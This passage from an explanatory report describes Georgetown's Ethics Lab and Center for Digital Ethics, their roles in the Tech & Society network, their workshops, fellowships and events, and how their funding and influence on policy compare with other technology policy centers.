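DeNardis was on the faculty team that launched the certificate, and she teaches its flagship course, "The Problem of AI: Emerging Governance Flashpoints in Artificial Intelligence". In Georgetown University's *How the College of Arts & Sciences Is Approaching AI Ethically*, the College's dean, David Edelstein, calls the name a "cheeky nod" to The Problem of God, one of Georgetown's signature courses. At the same event, DeNardis warned against reducing AI to large language models, since it is already used in cybersecurity and drug discovery.

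There is no evidence that Ethics Lab is involved in the certificate. Neither the College's description of the program nor Georgetown University's announcement, *New Certificate Program Prepares Students to Use AI Critically and Responsibly*, mentions the Lab, and questions and course proposals go to the College. The College, not CDE, owns the certificate, although CDE's director helped create it. The College can draw on courses from any of its departments. By Lorenson's count, more than 60 courses in the previous three years had engaged seriously with AI.

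The Lab could still contribute indirectly. Any instructor in a College department can propose a course, and credits can count toward both the certificate and a minor. If the College approved Ethics of AI & Health, a TES student could use it for both. Only College students would have this option, because foreign service, nursing and business students can take the TES minor but not the certificate.

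## Their place among Georgetown's technology policy centers

Most of Georgetown's technology policy work happens outside Ethics Lab and the CDE. The other eight members of Tech & Society include a national security think tank, two law school centers and an institute that writes for legislators. Each member keeps its own staff and goals and raises its own money. In *KGI*, a blog post he wrote as Georgetown's provost, Robert Groves called the research units' staff "research entrepreneurs" who pay for their work with outside grants and gifts.

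The network's job is to find where its members' work overlaps and give them a reason to collaborate, according to Georgetown Tech & Society's *About*. Georgetown Tech & Society's *Programs* describes its main tools as research fellowships, a fellowship for scholars who go to work in government, projects with a national network of universities, and designing new degrees. Tech & Society can't grant degrees, so other parts of the university run the degree programs it helps design, as the College does with TES.

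The members cover quite different fields:

| Field | Member | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Ethics Lab | Courses, exercises and advice |
| Ethics | Center for Digital Ethics | Research, teaching and policy commentary |
| Security | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Data-driven analysis of new technologies for decision-makers |
| Privacy | Center on Privacy & Technology | Law and policy on surveillance, and the communities it affects |
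| Law | Institute for Technology Law & Policy (the Tech Institute) | Training for law students and policymakers |
| Data | Massive Data Institute | Research that applies large datasets to public policy |
| Public services | Beeck Center | Better design and delivery of government services |
| Online information | Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) | Practical guidance for legislators, journalists and companies |
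| Communication | Communication, Culture & Technology | A master's degree |
| Computing | Department of Computer Science | Technical teaching and research |

The centers don't have to agree with one another. In 2022 Emily Tucker, who runs the Center on Privacy & Technology, explained in an article why her center had stopped using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning." Georgetown Tech & Society advertised the article to the whole network in its *News*, though CSET's work includes collecting international data on AI research.

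The CDE's outdated count of seven members probably dates from before KGI joined. Groves's post names seven research units (the two ethics units, CSET, the Beeck Center, the Massive Data Institute and the two law school centers) and then announces the addition of KGI, which makes eight. The master's program and the computer science department bring the total to ten. The CDE doesn't name its seven members, so this explanation is a guess.

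Even a count of ten members leaves out some of Georgetown's technology policy work. The Tech & Public Policy center at the McCourt School, Georgetown's school of public policy, is not a member, though the McCourt School's *Partnership Work* lists Tech & Society among its campus partners.

### Ethics Lab's workshops with CSET

In October 2019 Little and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, won an $85,991 grant to teach AI ethics to people preparing for government careers. The grant came from the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 21 universities that Georgetown helped found that year. According to Georgetown University's *Philosophy Professor Partners with CSET, Receives Grant* (2019), the two planned to pilot workshops that others could copy. The cohort was to be 35 people, or about $2,500 per person if all the money went to the workshops.

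The participants came from CSET, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They were an unusually good audience for a small ethics program because the fellowships place technologists in federal agencies and congressional offices. Elizabeth Edenberg gave a talk on AI and justice at the opening workshop on 6 March 2020. Small groups then worked through a case about bias in hiring that the team had built using details from real products, Ethics Lab reported.

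The next workshop, held online that November, dealt with a hypothetical weapon. In the scenario, U.S. Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, asks for permission to use a swarm of hundreds of drones that could identify, track and attack targets without a human operator. Igor Mikolic-Torreira of CSET and Mark Hanin, a postdoctoral fellow at the Lab, wrote the case. They modeled the swarm on remotely piloted armed drones and small, unarmed autonomous swarms.

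Hanin began with an overview of the ethics of risk and uncertainty. The groups then charted what could go wrong and what they couldn't know, identified the values behind their judgments, and recommended whether to allow the swarm and on what conditions. They worried about civilian deaths and the precedent the United States would set. Mitt Regan, a national security expert from the law school, pointed out that the law of armed conflict requires ethical judgments, so they would have faced the same problem in a legal review.

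The drone case is the clearest example of what the network can do. CSET contributed its knowledge of the technology and the military setting, which the Lab turned into a decision that participants had to make and defend. Ethics Lab announced a third workshop, on human rights and facial recognition, for spring 2021, but it is unclear whether it took place.

CSET has since worked with the CDE too. In February 2025, Mikolic-Torreira, by then CSET's director of analysis, joined the panel that followed Representative Jay Obernolte's remarks at the CDE, according to the CDE's *AI Policy, Technology, and Public Service*.

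### The Fritz Family Fellowship

The Fritz Family Fellowship pays students and postdoctoral researchers to work on the social effects of technology. Faculty from at least two parts of the university must design and supervise each project together. The program has more than doubled, from 17 fellows in 2020–21 to 38 in 2025–26, according to Georgetown Tech & Society's *Fritz Family Fellowship*.

One of the 2021–22 fellows was Meera Kolluri, a program assistant at Ethics Lab and a master's student in Communication, Culture & Technology. In her project, "From Control to Care", she started from the idea that many surveillance systems treat people as things to control, and asked how those systems would look if their designers had begun with care. Jonathan Healey, then the Lab's assistant director, supervised the project with Meg Leta Jones, now one of the CDE's leaders. Two undergraduates, Maddox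 Angerhofer and Joyce Yang, joined as research assistants.

The team studied three products: an ankle bracelet that monitors alcohol use, online test proctoring, and Go365, a workplace wellness app from the insurer Humana that rewards healthy habits with points. Jones told the students to avoid the most obviously bad example in each field so they would have something to argue about. The advice seems to have worked. In Ethics Lab's *The Gray Space*, Angerhofer described finding some real care in Go365, which lets people choose among many wearable devices and gives them more information about their own health. Kolluri concluded that care isn't always good or control always bad.

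The result is sensible but modest for a project that set out to replace one theory with another. The team had also planned a white paper for policymakers, a multimedia exhibition and a "hackathon" to redesign some of the systems, according to Ethics Lab's *Apply Now! Summer Undergraduate Fellowships on Ethical Design & Surveillance Technologies* (2021). There is no sign that the white paper appeared or the hackathon took place.

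The fellowship may also have helped staff the Lab. Hanin, Jason Farr and Minji Jang, who were all postdoctoral fellows at the Lab at some point, are listed as past Fritz fellows.

Professors with CDE ties have used the program to study larger questions of regulation. The Center for Digital Ethics' *Student Stories* describes a multi-year project in which Jones and the law professors Paul Ohm and Julie Cohen set out to redesign the institutions that govern technology companies, including details such as procurement and enforcement. In another project, Micah Sherr and Lisa Singh studied how people under internet censorship use the tools that get around it. Computer scientists had mostly focused on building such tools, and the team wanted evidence for policy guidelines on their use.

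By October 2026, Tech & Society was inviting faculty to propose new Fritz projects on five themes, including AI ethics. The current fellows' topics include chatbots, AI-generated images and ways to test AI systems. Any members, including Ethics Lab and the CDE, could propose a project together under the AI ethics theme.

### Tech & Society Week

The network's most public activity is an annual week of talks, workshops and student presentations. Ethics Lab helped with the program for the first one, in April 2022, according to The Hoya's *Tech and Society Week Connects Variety of Students and Departments*. The week can bring together people from the law school and the main campus, which are in different parts of Washington. Natalie Roisman, director of the Tech Institute, told The Hoya (2023) that she was always looking for ways to interest people who aren't lawyers in the law school's work.

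In March 2025 the CDE joined CSET and the Massive Data Institute to host a panel on AI incidents, cases where AI has caused harm. Speakers from technology, policy and law were to discuss how to define an incident, who collects and analyzes reports of harm, and what those efforts miss. The hosts suited the subject because counting incidents requires both data work and a partly ethical judgment about what counts as harm.

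The CDE also joined the computer science department to host Missy Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems, who spoke about generative AI in systems where a failure can kill people. Of the twelve events on the schedule from Georgetown Tech & Society (2025), the CDE co-hosted two, the Tech Institute hosted or co-hosted five, and Ethics Lab hosted none.

A year later the CDE used the week to present research by its own director. DeNardis and Anupam Chander, a law professor and CDE affiliate, lead one of the center's most substantial AI projects, a collaboration with researchers at Kyoto University on companion robots, which use AI to engage people's emotions. The researchers have used surveys and fMRI, a type of brain scan, to study how people respond to AI and robots, and they are also looking at ways to regulate companion robots. Georgetown Law's *Governance of Companion Robots* (2026) credits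 the project's grant to the McCourt School's Tech & Public Policy program, which is not one of the ten members.

Two other Georgetown initiatives ran the most prominent policy event of Tech & Society Week, a session where Senator Dick Durbin spoke about AI and democracy. Will Fleisher opened the next day's roundtable with Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO. The Center for Digital Ethics' *2026 Tech & Society Week* (2026) describes both events.

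### The Emergent Ethics Network

The CDE also belongs to the Emergent Ethics Network, a second network that groups centers by their interest in ethics instead of technology. The other three members are the Kennedy Institute, the Pellegrino Center for Clinical Bioethics and the Environmental Justice Commons. The network's *About the Network* explains that these centers are grouped together because problems in medicine, data and the environment overlap.

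The four directors lead the network and take turns as its head, according to the Emergent Ethics Network's list of people. Daniel Sulmasy, director of the Kennedy Institute, was the first head. DeNardis is therefore one of the network's leaders, but Little is not. Ethics Lab takes part through the Kennedy Institute, not as a separate member, so Sulmasy represents it, at least formally.

The difference in rank probably matters little day to day, because the network's visible activity is mostly talks and announcements. In April 2025 Sulmasy and Peter Marra, who heads the Environmental Justice Commons, discussed the ethics of claims that scientists had brought back the dire wolf. In March 2026 Farr, representing both the Lab and Georgetown's environmental institute, joined a conversation after a lecture by Cristina Richie, who studies "green bioethics". The Emergent Ethics Network's *News and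 Events* includes no joint project between Ethics Lab and the CDE.

### The university-wide AI Initiative

Georgetown has not announced a formal role for either ethics unit in its campus-wide AI Initiative. National Catholic Reporter (2026) names Groves as one of the initiative's leaders. He was interim president from November 2024 through June 2026 and now advises the president. His office proposed the CDE when he was provost, so he is likely to be sympathetic to the center.

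Much of the university's AI effort concerns the use of AI on campus. In February 2026 Groves announced that students, faculty and staff would get access to Google's Gemini, with safeguards to stop Google from training models on Georgetown's data, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Georgetown to offer generative AI tools to students, faculty* (2026). Georgetown University's *Artificial Intelligence at Georgetown* also lists a free short course on applied AI, a one-semester class called Foundations of AI, and a program that pairs professors with AI-fluent undergraduates to work on a course.

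In *Advancing Georgetown's Human-Centered Approach to AI*, the university's interim provost and the heads of its medical center and law school set out five priorities. The first is to continue Georgetown's leadership in technology and society with a "human-centered and ethically informed approach". They also promised to develop AI guidance with faculty. They named the university's teaching center and the Tech Institute as contributors, but not Ethics Lab or the CDE.

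The CDE still has some influence through individuals. DeNardis helped to create the College's AI certificate, and the university quoted Fleisher when it described its AI teaching in June 2026. The Lab's absence is harder to understand. It has worked with professors to redesign their courses since 2017, and exercises on when to rely on a chatbot could be useful now that Georgetown has given one to everyone on campus. The Lab's small staff may be the reason, or the Lab may have given advice that Georgetown hasn't publicized.

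### Money and routes to policy

The largest policy centers have received far more money than the ethics units. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million and later received another $42 million. KGI started with $30 million from the Knight Foundation and Georgetown, and the Beeck Center raised more than $11 million for its work on public benefits. The McNamara gift and the 2022 gift together brought Ethics Lab about $1.1 million, and DeNardis's endowed chair supports only one professor.

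The richer centers also have more direct ways to reach officials. CSET writes papers for people who make security decisions. KGI turns academic research into advice for policymakers and companies, and it wants courts to use more empirical evidence. KGI says one of its Fritz projects is tracing which studies lawyers and judges cite in cases about online platforms and how courts treat those studies. The Tech Institute runs an education network for state attorneys general, and the Beeck Center has built networks of technical staff in state and local government.

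Recent hiring has widened the gap. In 2025 Tech & Society and the Federation of American Scientists created fellowships for former federal officials. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Georgetown Federal Alumni Fellows and Digital Service Alumni Fellows* lists nine fellows at the Beeck Center, KGI and the Tech Institute, and none at either ethics unit.

Ethics Lab adds a way to practice making hard decisions. A security analyst can tell an official what a drone swarm might do, and a lawyer can explain the rules of war, but the official still has to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

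The CDE contributes mainly through its professors, who bring ethical questions into other centers' work. For example, Groves thanked DeNardis and Ohm for helping to conceive KGI. This influence may prove to be the CDE's most important effect on policy, but it is hard to measure because KGI will get any credit for its later work.

No law, agency rule or company practice can be traced to either unit on the available evidence. The CDE's stated aims include "influencing policy and practice", but its public record consists of events, commentary and research, and doesn't show that these changed any decisions. DeNardis's place on the Council on Foreign Relations task force shows that people outside Georgetown value her expertise, but not that a government has adopted her advice.

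Ethics Lab comes closest with its HIV guidance, but the account of that work is from Georgetown and its partners. No funder or health ministry appears to have announced that it follows the guidance.

Groves had every reason to be generous in his post on KGI, but he claimed less for Ethics Lab and the CDE than for CSET and the Tech Institute. He credited CSET with papers that "directly affect policy decision-makers" and the Tech Institute with helping many federal agencies. He cited Ethics Lab's design work on problems such as clinical trials during pregnancy, and only the recent launch of the CDE. His claims for CSET and the Tech Institute are also Georgetown's own account, and he gave no example of a decision that their work had changed.

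The 2020 workshops may have had effects that no one recorded. For example, a fellow who argued over the drone swarm in November might have been advising a congressional committee on autonomous weapons a year later. Neither Ethics Lab nor CSET has published a follow-up that would show this.
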